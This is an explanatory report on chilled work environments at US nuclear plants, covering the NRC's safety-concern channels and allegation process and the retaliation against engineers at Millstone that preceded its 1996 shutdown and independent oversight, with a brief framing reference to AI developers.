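# Chilled Work Environments and Employee Safety Concerns at US Nuclear Plants, with Lessons for AI Developers

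## How a safety concern travels through a nuclear plant

A chilled work environment is a workplace in which people keep safety concerns to themselves because they expect to be punished for speaking up or expect nothing to change. The term comes from the US nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial nuclear plants, has tried to prevent, detect and repair chilled work environments since the 1990s. The company that holds a plant's licence, known as the licensee, is responsible for running the plant safely, and both it and the NRC rely on workers to report problems. Companies that train the most capable AI models also depend on their staff to notice and report faults, and they can study the nuclear system's three decades of experience.

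The following definitions come from the NRC's *Management of Allegations* (2024), the directive its staff follow when someone brings them a concern. In a safety-conscious work environment (SCWE, pronounced "skwee"), people feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation, and managers review, rank and resolve those concerns and report back in good time. A chilling effect occurs when an event, interaction, decision or policy change makes people think that someone is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. It becomes a chilled work environment once it is no longer isolated and affects several people, a shift crew, a department or a level of the organization.

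Under these definitions, a SCWE requires that employees get answers to their concerns as well as feel free to raise them, so a plant that punishes nobody but ignores every report does not have one. A chilling effect depends on what employees perceive, so a manager can cause one by accident, for instance by moving an engineer to a duller job for good reasons a week after she complained about a pump.

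### Four places to take a doubt about a valve

In an invented example, an engineer is checking an old calculation for a motor-driven valve. If a certain pipe breaks, the valve has to close against the full force of the escaping water, and the calculation is meant to show that the motor is strong enough. She thinks it assumes too little friction. If she is right, the valve could stall halfway when the pipe breaks. It would still pass its routine tests, because those run without the rush of water.

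She usually goes to her supervisor first. Line management runs this channel, the supervisor knows who is asking, and there may be no written record. The NRC encourages workers to start here because the licensee has primary responsibility for safety and can act fastest. The matter often ends here, when the supervisor either finds test data that justify the friction value or agrees with her and has someone redo the calculation. But the plant may be a week from restarting after a refuelling shutdown, and a weak valve would mean delay. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) suggests training managers to notice when operational or maintenance goals are making them less receptive. If the supervisor replies that the calculation has been fine for twenty years, or never replies, she has a reason to take her concern further.

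She can then report the valve through the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording, ranking and fixing problems. Dan Stoddard, chief nuclear officer of Dominion Energy, which owns the Millstone plant in Connecticut, said in The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that a worker who finds a problem with equipment, a procedure or a process writes a condition report, which the plant reviews and evaluates. Reviewers may ask whether the equipment can still do its job and whether the plant has to notify the NRC. For a significant problem, they should also look for the root cause and for other places where the same fault could exist. That last step matters here because earlier engineers may have reused the calculation for other valves. A signed report can pass through several departments, so more people now know who raised the concern.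 Leaving it unsigned may do little to hide her identity if only a few people at the plant understand valve friction. She is likely to take the concern elsewhere if it stays at low priority, or if the person who approved the calculation closes the report.

The employee concerns program (ECP) is the plant's channel outside the chain of command. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Safety Concerns* page offers it to workers as an independent and confidential alternative to their manager, and the contractor BHI Energy accepts anonymous submissions, according to its *Employee Concerns Program*. ECP staff learn the engineer's name unless she withholds it, and they should protect it as far as the case allows. The NRC even addresses the location of the office, which should be easy to reach but private enough for workers to visit discreetly. Confidentiality is still limited because another engineer will have to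 check the friction value. The program is also independent only of her line managers, not of the company, which pays the ECP staff. A worker who thinks the problem extends to top management may therefore doubt that using the program would help.

She could also have gone to the NRC on the first day, without trying anything else. Two resident inspectors work at each operating plant, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), and she can speak to either of them. She can also write, email or call a toll-free safety hotline. According to an NRC brochure for workers, staff will typically ask whether she has talked to her supervisor and to the ECP, what they answered, and, if she has not talked to them, why not, but she does not need an answer to every question.

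Whether the NRC treats her concern as an allegation depends partly on how she describes it to a resident inspector. The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in regulated activity whose validity nobody has yet established. Problems that plant employees mention in routine official conversation do not count. Neither does a problem already in the corrective action program, unless she can explain why the plant has handled it badly or is going to. If she tells the inspector only that there is an open condition report on the valve, she has not made an allegation, but she has made one if she tells him that the plant closed the report without redoing the calculation.

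### What the NRC does on receipt

Any NRC employee can receive an allegation, however minor, and nothing said to the agency is off the record. The employee writes the allegation down and passes it, ordinarily within five calendar days, to an Office Allegation Coordinator, who tracks each case from receipt to closure. If a caller will not leave a name, staff record the number shown on caller ID and tell the caller that they have it. Staff must also report any sign that this practice is harming the program, so the agency evidently recognizes that it might. An anonymous caller can agree on a code phrase to use when asking about the case later. The coordinator gives the case a number in a database that contains no names, and the NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016) prohibits staff from keeping a separate list that matches case numbers to people.

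The engineer should receive a letter within about 30 days restating her concerns, so that she can correct anything the staff misunderstood. An Allegation Review Board meets during the same period. Its members are a senior manager, the coordinator and at least one other person from the responsible office, with an investigator and a lawyer available if the case involves wrongdoing or retaliation. Staff generally do not check the claim or mention it to the plant until the board has met. However, managers can act at once on what the NRC calls an overriding safety issue, a threat to public health, safety or security that may be immediate or significant.

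The board weighs the safety significance of each concern and decides how to evaluate it. NRC technical staff can inspect, which here would mean getting the calculation and checking the friction value themselves. The Office of Investigations, whose agents gather testimony and documents, gets involved if the engineer alleges wrongdoing, meaning a violation that is deliberate or shows careless disregard for the rules. An honest mistake about friction would not qualify, but choosing the value to get the desired result might. The board can also send the matter to the licensee and ask for a written evaluation. The NRC calls this a request for information and reserves "referral" for matters it sends to other agencies or to its own inspector general. The board can combine these options, and it reconvenes if new information changes its assessment or if a technical concern is still open after six months.

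The directive gives regional offices a large part in this process. The NRC's *Changes Ahead*, from April 2026, describes a plan to move reactor inspection staff from headquarters and all four regions into a new office under a Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector by midsummer, so some of the directive's titles may be out of date.

### When the plant can guess who complained

NRC policy is to ask the licensee about a concern whenever possible and appropriate. The licensee has ready access to the staff, equipment and documents involved, and the way it responds helps the NRC judge how it treats employee concerns.

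In the engineer's case, a letter could identify her without naming her. It asks the plant to evaluate the friction value in one particular calculation. Perhaps four people have opened that file in the past year, and one of them argued with her supervisor about friction in March. The NRC's recommendation that workers go to management first makes this worse, because a worker who followed it has already told the likely readers of the letter what she thinks. A vaguer letter would protect her better, but a plant that receives a general question about its valve calculations will probably reply that they are correct.

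NRC staff generally do not send a plant a letter asking about a worker's concern if they cannot describe the concern in enough detail without exposing her. They may send it anyway if there is an overriding safety issue, or if she understands the risk and does not object. They also hold back if the request could compromise an investigation or inspection, or if she accuses senior managers or the people who would receive the letter. They should make all reasonable efforts to tell her before it goes out. The NRC keeps the letter off the public docket and sets limits in it on who may see it. It also asks the plant to explain how it chose independent and qualified reviewers, how many people they interviewed and what they asked. NRC staff then verify at least part of the reply and can inspect for themselves if it is inadequate. Most of these safeguards improve the quality of the plant's answer but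 do little to protect the worker from a manager who has already worked out that she contacted the NRC.

An overriding safety issue reverses the usual priorities, so staff normally telephone the licensee without waiting for the engineer's view, though they try to let her know.

An inspection protects her identity better. Inspectors write up the problem without acknowledging that anyone raised it, and without a senior official's approval, no one may tell the licensee that an allegation prompted the visit. But an inspector who asks for that one calculation still gives the licensee a hint that someone raised a concern about it.

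Her name also has formal limits on its protection, and staff must explain them to her early on. Inside the agency only people who need the name get it, and according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* (2023) review boards generally do not use names at all. Outside the agency, the NRC may disclose it:

- to deal with an overriding safety issue
- to comply with a court order, or to inform Congress or another government body
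- to pursue a wrongdoing investigation or support an enforcement hearing
- where the Freedom of Information Act requires it
- if she has gone public herself

If a worker complains to the NRC of retaliation, which the agency calls discrimination, it will give her name to her employer because it sees no way to investigate otherwise. If she insists on secrecy, it normally does not investigate. A worker who is too frightened to give details of a technical concern can ask for a signed confidentiality agreement, but the NRC grants these sparingly and they have exceptions.

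### The closing letter

The NRC aims to finish a simple technical case in about six months and sends progress letters if it takes longer. The closing letter goes through the engineer's concerns one by one, with what staff did and what they concluded. If the plant supplied an evaluation, the letter also covers that and the NRC's opinion of it. Being right about the facts is not always enough for the NRC to count a concern as substantiated. If the friction value is out of date but the motor has strength to spare, the letter should acknowledge that she was right about the value and explain why staff found no inadequacy. Staff can also close a concern because they had too little information to reach a conclusion. If she thinks the answer is wrong or incomplete, she can write back. The board then has to meet again, and the NRC normally responds within 30 days.

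The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has told the agency of complaints about how this works in practice. POGO had heard that NRC staff used an old case they had failed to substantiate to discredit a new alleger in advance, and that staff told someone with new information that they had already looked into the matter. These reports are second-hand and include no numbers. If they are accurate, the damage extends beyond the individual cases, because colleagues who hear about such a reply may conclude that the last channel is no more useful than the others.

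### Why silence weakens several safeguards at once

Nuclear plants have several layers of protection: backup equipment, periodic tests, the corrective action program and outside inspection. If one layer misses a fault, another should catch it. This works as long as the layers fail for different reasons, but several of them depend on people being willing to say that something looks wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four channels fails to get a serious fault fixed one time in ten when a worker uses it, and that the failures are independent. A worker who tries all four then fails one time in 10,000. But if she is too frightened or discouraged to try any of them in one case out of twenty, the overall failure rate rises to slightly more than one in twenty, about 500 times higher. Adding a fifth channel would barely change that rate.

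In practice, fear is less uniform than that. Someone who distrusts her manager may still call the hotline, which is one reason the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* examines how many allegations come from a plant's own workforce. Still, the arithmetic explains why the NRC cares about a department's general mood as well as individual complaints.

Backup hardware does not solve the problem either. If a second valve sits behind the first but both motors were sized using the same calculation, both can stall together, and the engineer's doubt is the only warning the plant has.

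Inspectors might find the error unprompted, but the NRC tells workers that its inspectors see only a sample of daily activity. Changes the NRC adopted in March 2026, together with others from 2025 and some still proposed, would also cut baseline inspection hours by 38 percent. The agency cites the industry's improved performance and says its oversight will remain effective. That may be right, but with fewer inspection hours, people inside the plant will have to find more of the faults themselves.

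Fear also makes the checks that follow a report less reliable. When a plant evaluates a concern for the NRC, its reviewers may interview the engineer's colleagues, and those who have learned to keep quiet will say the calculation looks fine. The NRC also warns that retaliation over one concern can discourage workers from raising others. A welder who has never met the engineer but knows what happened to her may not report a cracked weld.

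## How Millstone punished engineers and lost its internal warnings

From the late 1980s, engineers at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut raised concerns that turned out to be largely right. Managers resisted, and several of the engineers then lost assignments, standing or jobs. Their coworkers saw this happen repeatedly. Some went quiet, and others took their concerns to the NRC. By the spring of 1996, all three of the station's reactors were shut down.

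Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, ran the plant through its subsidiary Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, which held the licences. Most of what follows comes from NRC files and *Nuclear Warriors*, Time's March 1996 cover story. These sources agree on the outline but differ on some important points.

### Paul Blanch and the failed transmitters

The first case involved transmitters, which measure conditions such as flow and send the readings to the system that automatically shuts down a reactor. During the first operating cycle of Millstone's Unit 3, five of twelve transmitters made by Rosemount failed. In November 1987 the plant began to evaluate whether this was a "substantial safety hazard", which it would have to report to the NRC.

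*Millstone Unit 3* (Wilson, 1992), an NRC investigator's report, traced what happened to the form. The engineer who did the technical review concluded that there was a hazard. A manager held the form for about six weeks, then told the engineer's supervisor that the vice presidents did not want to see needless findings of this kind. The engineer refused to change his answer. The supervisor agreed with him but crossed out the engineer's name, reversed the finding and signed the form himself. He testified that he did so because the manager wrote his performance reviews. The engineer then bypassed his whole chain of command and went to a member of the plant's review board. The board restored the original finding in March 1988, and the company notified the NRC. The process had taken 62 working days, against a suggested maximum of 28.

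So the internal system did produce the right answer, but only because one engineer was willing to make his manager furious.

Paul Blanch, who supervised a group of instrumentation engineers, became involved about a year later. With the company's permission, he also worked on the transmitters for an industry research institute. On 30 March 1989 he gave his views at a meeting between the company and the NRC, and NRC inspectors later described his conduct there as appropriate and beneficial. Four days after the meeting his manager called him in, and the next day Blanch complained in writing of harassment. The company hired outside consultants, who found that he had been right about the safety issue and that managers had harassed him.

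On 14 September, senior managers met to discuss accusations that people in Blanch's group were abusing their time and expenses. The audit director noted in a memo of the meeting that an earlier investigation had found Blanch "correct on both counts". The managers decided to audit the group anyway. The auditors contacted Blanch on 29 September, the same day a senior vice president signed letters reprimanding Blanch's managers for harassment.

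The company's president testified that the audit was even-handed and that the accusations came from a credible source. That may be true, and the company did suspend two of Blanch's subordinates. But one executive testified that he would not have been involved in the audit without the transmitter dispute, and the senior vice president admitted that he had not been fully candid with Blanch about the reason for it. The auditors cleared Blanch, but his next performance review was critical, after favourable reviews from 1985 to 1988. The Labor Department found in December 1989 that the company had discriminated against him, and he settled with the company two months later. In August 1990, after an internal grievance process, the company withdrew the reprimands of three managers.

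Wilson substantiated the harassment in August 1992, nearly three and a half years after the meeting with the NRC, and held five managers directly or indirectly responsible, up to the level of senior vice president. People in neighbouring offices had long since seen an engineer speak to the regulator and get audited, while his managers' punishment disappeared.

### What George Galatis found in the fuel pool

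In March 1992, George Galatis, a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, was ordering a part for a heat exchanger that helped cool Unit 1's spent-fuel pool, the deep tank of water where the plant stored used fuel. Fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops because its fission products keep decaying. Galatis needed to know how much heat the pool had to handle to choose the right part, but he found no calculation in the safety report for what the plant was actually doing.

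The plant's safety report covered two cases. In the normal case, workers would move a third of the reactor's fuel into the pool after it had cooled in the reactor for 150 hours, and the pool's heat exchangers were large enough for that load. In the abnormal case, they would move all of the fuel (a full-core offload) after 250 hours. The pool's own cooling could not handle that load without the shutdown cooling system, which ordinarily removes heat from the reactor.

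Unit 1 had been treating the abnormal case as routine. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) listed ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991 in which workers began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed. In seven of them, workers began before 150 hours. According to Time, operators' logs that Galatis later pulled from company files showed fuel moving after only 65 hours. The NRC did not publish a shortest time, but its list is consistent with that figure.

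Both the early start and the amount of fuel added heat. By the usual rule of thumb for decay heat, a core gives off roughly one and a half times as much heat 65 hours after shutdown as it does after 250. Moving a whole core instead of a third of one adds even more. Galatis worked out that the plant was putting 23 million BTU (presumably per hour) into a pool that the company had analysed for 8 million. That is nearly three times as much, about what three times the fuel should produce.

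Time reported that ignoring the requirements saved about two weeks per refuelling, when replacement power cost $500,000 a day. That comes to about $7 million each time. The shorter cooling time can account for only part of the two weeks, since cooling for 65 hours instead of 250 saves just under eight days.

The NRC eventually judged Millstone less harshly than Time had in some respects. Time wrote that federal guidelines allowed older plants like Millstone to move only a third of the core under normal conditions. The NRC concluded that routine full-core offloads were not in themselves a violation, and that it had encouraged them as a way to reduce risk during shutdowns. The agency had some stake in this conclusion because it had accepted the practice at many plants. It also found that the early offloads had no actual safety consequences, because the pool never exceeded its temperature limit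 while the shutdown cooling system was helping to cool it.

The NRC did, however, agree with Galatis on the timing. In most of these outages, the heat exceeded what the pool's own heat exchangers could remove. For more than a decade, the plant connected the two cooling systems without a written procedure. The company also sent the NRC analyses that implied it was following the 150- and 250-hour assumptions. The agency attributed all this to "careless disregard" of its requirements.

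### Three years of being right

Galatis showed his colleague George Betancourt what he had found and said they should tell the NRC. Betancourt agreed but warned him, "you're dogmeat." According to Time, Galatis first spent two years trying to fix the problem inside the company. He wrote a memo in June 1992 and heard nothing for three months, until he filed an internal violation notice and Betancourt wrote in support. In January 1993 he persuaded the licensing director to bring in a consultant. The consultant agreed with Galatis and later warned that if the main cooling system failed, the pool could reach 216°F, hot enough to boil. The company then hired a second firm, which also agreed, and later a retired NRC official. The official questioned Galatis's motives at first but eventually recommended that the company reward him.

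Eric DeBarba, then vice president of nuclear engineering, set up a task force on what people at the company called "George's issues". He told Time that the calculations were too conservative, that the pool had never boiled, and that there would be plenty of time to respond to a problem. The NRC later found that the pool had stayed within its limit, which gives his view some support. But DeBarba was relying on past experience, and the safety rules required an analysis the company did not have.

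In October 1993 the company reported to the NRC that Unit 1's pool might have been able to exceed its design temperature of 150°F. The report presented a full-core offload starting at 150 hours as a hypothetical and omitted at least seven outages in which workers had started sooner. The NRC recorded a violation but issued no formal citation. In 1999 it wrote that it would have taken stronger action if it had known the extent of the practice. When the company filed the report, it had been discussing the concern for more than a year, yet it gave the NRC a weaker version than Galatis had given his managers.

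Galatis went to the NRC in April 1994 and eventually listed 16 problems. He waited months to hear from an investigator, who then discussed his charges with the company. The NRC called this breach of confidentiality inadvertent. Galatis said that his performance rating fell, that the company sent his personnel file to its lawyers, and that DeBarba offered to move him out of the nuclear group. Meetings went silent when he walked in. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that people left when he sat down in the cafeteria and that coworkers spread a rumour that he was an alcoholic. DeBarba told Time that he was unaware of any harassment. Most of the detail comes from Galatis, so the evidence of retaliation is weaker than in Blanch's case, where investigators had managers' testimony and notes.

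Betancourt gave evidence to an NRC inspector on 10 July 1995. He said that within a week a human-resources officer went over the company's termination policies with him. The officer called his account of that meeting slanted. Betancourt also said that on 1 August DeBarba told him he was being reassigned and had to start thinking "company".

The company had meanwhile asked the NRC to amend Unit 1's licence to allow routine full-core offloads. Galatis helped write the application, which included the cooling improvements he had wanted for three years. He then petitioned the NRC to reject it and suspend the licence for 60 days. Newspapers were now covering the dispute. A senior vice president warned staff that antinuclear activists wanted to close the station and eliminate 2,500 jobs, and a colleague with a daughter told Galatis that he was taking food out of her mouth. According to a letter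 from the NRC (1996) to a local resident, the agency approved the amendment, with new controls, on 9 November 1995, and the company finished moving the fuel ten days later.

Galatis left with a severance agreement in 1996. He told Time that he would not do it again.

### What the colleagues learned

In November 1993 the company reorganized its nuclear engineering staff and demoted two supervisors who had strong performance ratings. An NRC case analysis (1999) concluded that their safety work had contributed to the demotions. One of them had backed a subordinate's concern about spent fuel. The NRC (2024) lists an April 1999 violation notice with a finding that DeBarba deliberately discriminated against a supervisor.

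The same supervisor's work on a valve called CU-29 shows how people adapted even before anyone was demoted. The valve was part of Unit 1's containment, the barrier meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. He had no money to test it, but concluded that it would leak after 22 years without maintenance, which implied shutting the reactor down. He offered managers two options instead of saying so: shut down until someone had assessed the valve, or rely on the precise wording of the licence and keep running until the next refuelling. He admitted to investigators that he was passing the buck. When plant and licensing staff asked him to put the option of continued running first, he did. He also removed a statement about deficiencies in the licence at the request of someone from the licensing department.

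The licensing department later wrote its own report, which concluded that containment was fine. The supervisor lost the project in the reorganization. It took about three years for tests to show that the valve was unreliable and for staff to vote 17 to 1 that containment did not meet requirements. In an internal memo on the lessons of the affair, manager Matt Kupinski wrote that "a chilling environment existed" and that people were reluctant and afraid.

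Kupinski had his own reason to think so. In October 1993 the other demoted supervisor had sent senior managers an angry memo defending his analysis of some overworked heat exchangers. Kupinski told investigators that a director responded by telling him, "I can make or break you", and that he took this as a threat to his group as well. The director denied saying it. Kupinski told the supervisor about the remark soon afterwards.

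Northeast Utilities disputed that its managers had retaliated. Its fullest argument is in Northeast Nuclear Energy Company's *Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit No. 1* (1994), a response to the NRC about another engineer. In 1989 this engineer had concluded that an emergency cooling system could not be relied on if a pipe break coincided with a loss of outside power. The company reported the problem, but NRC investigators found that managers had harassed the engineer over the evaluation and then refused the engineer a job because of it. The company replied that the manager involved had only asked probing questions and that another candidate was better. It argued that harassment should be judged by how a reasonable nuclear worker would have taken the manager's behaviour, and suggested that this engineer might have been unusually sensitive.

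This is a fair legal argument, and some disappointed engineers may not have been victims. But it does little to address the chilling effect, because coworkers act on what they think happened, and by 1996 they had many reasons to suspect retaliation. According to Time, about two dozen employees had claimed in recent years that the company fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns. In January 1996 the company laid off 100 people and required them to promise not to sue for harassment in order to receive severance pay. Four engineers said they were on the list because they had given evidence for Blanch. The company denied any connection.

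### Ten years of complaints

On 12 December 1995 the NRC's top staff official set up a team, the Millstone Independent Review Group, to examine how the company and the agency had handled workers' concerns over the previous ten years. The group studied selected cases in depth, looking for root causes and common patterns. It presented its findings at public meetings near the plant in August 1996, after a private meeting with people who had brought complaints.

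The group found that the NRC had received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. The group took this as a sign that the company's own programs were not resolving concerns, according to the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996). It also found that managers often identified problems but did not fix them, were reluctant to admit mistakes, lacked skill in handling concerns and generally did not support the employees who raised them. Employees believed that managers responsible for retaliation escaped proper discipline, an understandable belief given the withdrawn reprimands.

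The group wrote in its executive summary (NRC, 1996) that the vast majority of the concerns had little safety significance. But many pointed to potentially important problems with procedures, equipment tagging or quality assurance, and a few proved significant for safety.

Managers still had reason to be patient with people who complained, because nobody could tell in advance which concerns were important. Galatis's concern began with a missing number in a parts order. A plant that discourages forty minor complaints a year will probably also lose the one or two it badly needs to hear, because workers deciding whether to speak up often do not know whether their concern is minor.

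A chilled workplace can produce many complaints to the regulator, even if fear may have reduced reporting inside some departments. Time cited an NRC study that put safety and harassment allegations from Northeast's workers at three times the industry average, and the NRC (1997) found that Millstone had more allegations than any other site in the first eight months of fiscal 1996. Yet according to an internal company document from 1996, 38 percent of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly.

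These numbers fit together if workers who had given up on their managers and the company's concerns program took their complaints to the regulator instead, while an unknown number told nobody. The fact that so many workers preferred to go outside the company was a more useful warning than the total, which by itself might have suggested that Millstone had an outspoken workforce.

The average of 42 does not prove this by itself, because the group's published findings omit the number of concerns workers raised inside the company, so the share that went outside is unknown. A few persistent people can also account for many complaints. Donald Del Core, an instrument technician whom the company fired in 1991 and later paid a settlement, told Christianity Today that he and one other employee had filed about 1,000. The review group's average implies only about 420 allegations from the whole site in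 ten years, though the two figures need not conflict, since one allegation can contain many concerns. The case for displacement is convincing mainly because the company's internal studies independently found that its channels were failing.

### What the company already knew

"None of the findings of this team are new", the review group wrote. Northeast Utilities had been studying the problem for five years:

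- In August 1991 an internal task group reported a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers, and insufficient attention to routine concerns.
- In May 1995 an outside evaluator found that the culture of the 1980s persisted in part, and that attitudes still got in the way of identifying and solving problems.
- On 29 January 1996 an internal team concluded that the Nuclear Safety Concerns Program, as the company called its ECP, had been ineffective and still was. The team found that managers tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them.
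- In July 1996 another company team blamed weak leadership and low standards at the top of the nuclear organization.

In 1991, Mario Bonaca, the director of engineering, had also given the company's president, Bernard Fox, a report that warned of a "cultural problem" and of managers who tolerated wilful violations. Fox told Time that the company had been working on the problem, but fundamental change in a complex technical environment was hard.

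It probably was hard, but the January 1996 team gave more specific reasons for the lack of progress. Managers had not carried out earlier recommendations in a coordinated way, nobody was accountable for doing so, and senior executives had never properly supported the concerns program. Time also reported a bonus system that favoured employees who avoided raising expensive safety issues. The company said it had separate bonuses for people who did raise them, though Galatis never received one. The company was also planning to cut its nuclear workforce by a third over five years, but insisted that this would not affect safety.

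Millstone's experience suggests that surveys and reviews may not solve this sort of problem. By 1996 the company had paid for an accurate diagnosis several times, but it was treating its reviewers much as it had treated Galatis, even though consultants had repeatedly agreed with him too.

### The NRC's share of the failure

Workers who gave up on the company and turned to the NRC found a regulator with serious problems of its own. The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency itself, looked into the fuel-pool case in 1995. NRC Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson summarized the results in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman (NRC, 1995). Regional staff had known that Unit 1 was moving full cores but told the Inspector General that they had not realized this was inconsistent with the plant's safety report. Headquarters staff had missed opportunities to evaluate the practice. The Inspector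 General found no evidence of a conspiracy to cover it up, but Leo Norton, the acting Inspector General, told Time that "the agency completely failed."

Five resident inspectors were working at Millstone by early 1996, so a lack of inspectors on site was evidently not the difficulty. They could see the fuel being moved, but to recognize the problem they also had to know what the safety report assumed. Galatis, whose job led him to check those assumptions, saw the problem easily.

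The review group identified six problem areas in the NRC's general handling of workers: the agency was not sensitive or responsive enough, followed up poorly on retaliation, enforced its rules unclearly, had ineffective ways of inspecting for these problems, coordinated awkwardly with the Labor Department, and ran its allegation program badly. The group also found an underlying attitude that allegations were a burden and took staff away from more important work. It thought the same weaknesses could exist across the agency.

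Fines did little to compensate. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (June 1996) proposed a $100,000 penalty for retaliation against a contractor's radiation-protection technician. It was the third penalty for discrimination at Northeast since May 1993. The company denied the charge and asked for reconsideration of the labour judge's decision on which it was based. At the replacement-power price *Time* quoted, $100,000 would have covered less than five hours of one reactor's downtime.

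The NRC argued in its defence that it had already begun to reform. In July 1993 it had set up a review team to reassess how it protected workers from retaliation, and the Millstone group acknowledged changes in policy and enforcement guidance since then. Audits of the allegation program in 1996 found that NRC staff were tracking and completing cases better than a year earlier, although some replies were late and staff had mistakenly revealed workers' identities several times. The defence is partly reasonable, because many of the cases in a ten-year review ending in 1995 predated the reforms, so the review could not show how well the reforms worked.

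Later evidence was less favourable. In December 1998 the Inspector General issued a report on how NRC staff had handled complaints of harassment and intimidation at Millstone. *Statement of David Lochbaum*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, says the report documented numerous failures involving an office the NRC had created for Millstone alone, many of them because the agency did not follow its own procedures. Lochbaum was a critic of the NRC and had himself struggled to get its attention over another plant's fuel pool in 1992. If his summary is accurate, better procedures were not enough even at the site getting the most attention.

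The Nuclear Energy Advisory Council (1997), which Connecticut's legislature had set up, concluded that the NRC shared responsibility with Northeast Utilities for letting the conditions at Millstone continue for years.

### Three reactors shut down

Unit 1 stopped for refuelling in the autumn of 1995 and did not start again. In December the NRC demanded a review of every system at the unit, with the results submitted under oath. It said it would use them to decide whether to suspend, modify or revoke the licence. Galatis had asked for a review of that breadth almost two years earlier. DeBarba assigned 100 engineers to the NRC review, and they found more than 5,000 items to deal with before the unit could restart. Units 2 and 3 shut down in early 1996, and problems turned up there too.

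The NRC inferred from the number of deficiencies at the three units that some employees had been reluctant to report what they knew. That inference is uncertain, because a hundred engineers told to look for problems will find some that nobody had noticed, and many of the 5,000 items may have been trivial. But engineers had noticed and reported the problems with the fuel pool and the CU-29 valve, and managers had kept them unresolved for years.

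On 29 January 1996, the day the company's internal team declared the concerns program ineffective, the NRC placed all three units on its watch list of plants with significant weaknesses. By August they were the only US reactors in the list's lowest category, for plants that could not restart without the commissioners' approval. In October the NRC ordered the company to accept independent oversight of how it treated employees' concerns.

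In December 1997 the agency also imposed a fine of $2.1 million, a record at the time. The shutdown cost far more. Repair bills and lost income from the idle reactors brought Northeast Utilities close to bankruptcy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2017). Unit 3 did not restart until July 1998 and Unit 2 until 1999, and Unit 1 never ran again.

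## How outside oversight was used to repair Millstone

The NRC's order of 24 October 1996 barred Northeast Utilities from running any of Millstone's three reactors until it had written a plan for handling workers' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and had hired an outside organization to monitor how it carried out the plan. This gave the company a much stronger reason to act than the NRC's fines had.

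### What the order required

The company had 60 days to submit its plan and begin carrying it out. The NRC required the plan to address the root causes that the agency's review group and the company's team had identified that year. The company had 30 days to propose the outside organization, or third party, and the NRC had to approve the choice.

The third party's team could not include anyone who had been directly involved in the Millstone activities it would oversee. As a group, its members had to be able to audit engineering reviews, judge the company's investigations of harassment and survey the workforce. They also had to write an oversight plan for the NRC to approve, and the public could comment on both that plan and the company's.

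The third party's staff had a right to "unfettered site access" once they had met the NRC's access requirements. They had to report at least quarterly to the company and the NRC at the same time, so managers could not hold back a bad report from the regulator. The order also required managers, who had let earlier reviewers' recommendations lapse, to respond to every recommendation the third party made.

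Workers could also bring concerns directly to the third party, but the NRC evidently did not want it to become another complaints office. The third party had to encourage workers to go first to the company and, if they refused, to the NRC. If they refused that too, it had to take the concern and pass it to the NRC. It could limit who learned a worker's name but could not withhold the name from the NRC. These rules made concerns less likely to get lost between organizations, but they offered little to workers who distrusted both the company and the NRC, and workers at Millstone had good reasons to distrust both.

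The order set no end date for oversight, which would continue until the company showed by its performance that it had corrected the underlying conditions "to the satisfaction of the NRC". This standard left much to the NRC's judgement, and in 1999 the commissioners disagreed about what should follow.

### Little Harbor Consultants

Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants. Its team leader had chaired a senior review team at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, another member had coordinated the ECP at the South Texas Project, and a third was a lawyer specializing in wrongful discharge and discrimination. NRC staff interviewed each member at length by telephone and had the firm and Northeast certify under oath that Little Harbor was financially independent. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper to the commissioners from the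 agency's top staff official, describes these checks.

The NRC gave conditional approval in April 1997 and approved the oversight plan on 14 July, almost nine months after the order. Little Harbor had already started work, and in May it told the company that the company's own plan was an adequate approach but did not cover everything in the order, neglected the ordinary channels for reporting problems and lacked clear criteria for success. The missing criteria were probably the most serious fault, since without them nobody could have said when the company had done enough. The company revised its plan.

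The NRC had to supervise Little Harbor as well. The firm's first quarterly report, in November 1997, did little more than refer readers to its slides and other meeting papers, and NRC staff told the commissioners that it fell short of what the firm had promised. Until early 1998, Little Harbor also had no formal way of tracking the company's responses to its recommendations. By March it had made about 111 recommendations. By April it had fully accepted the company's responses to 43, accepted 24 subject to monitoring, and found that 40 needed further evaluation.

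### What the company changed

Northeast replaced most of its nuclear leadership. Bruce Kenyon took over the nuclear subsidiary in September 1996. He said at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998) that all but one of the officers and about 85 percent of the directors were new. He had also hired Paul Blanch as a consultant. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reported that teams from other utilities temporarily took over key management functions, with a Virginia Power executive leading the recovery of Unit 2.

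Kenyon left the design of the new ECP to a task force of volunteers, many of whom had had bad experiences raising concerns. The old program had three or four full-time staff. By April 1998 the new one had about 25, most of them contractors. A trained interviewer wrote down each concern, checked the wording with the worker and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, other staff classified the concern and proposed a way to resolve it, and an investigator looked into it. Staff protected workers' names even when the workers had not asked for confidentiality.

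The ECP still had problems after it gained the extra staff. In July 1997 Little Harbor found that the ECP was not following its own manual or resolving concerns consistently, and that some employees were losing confidence in it. By December Little Harbor considered it effective. NRC evaluators read 18 case files and found the investigations unbiased, though ECP staff had closed one case too early. In two of the cases, the evaluators independently confirmed that the company had made the promised corrections.

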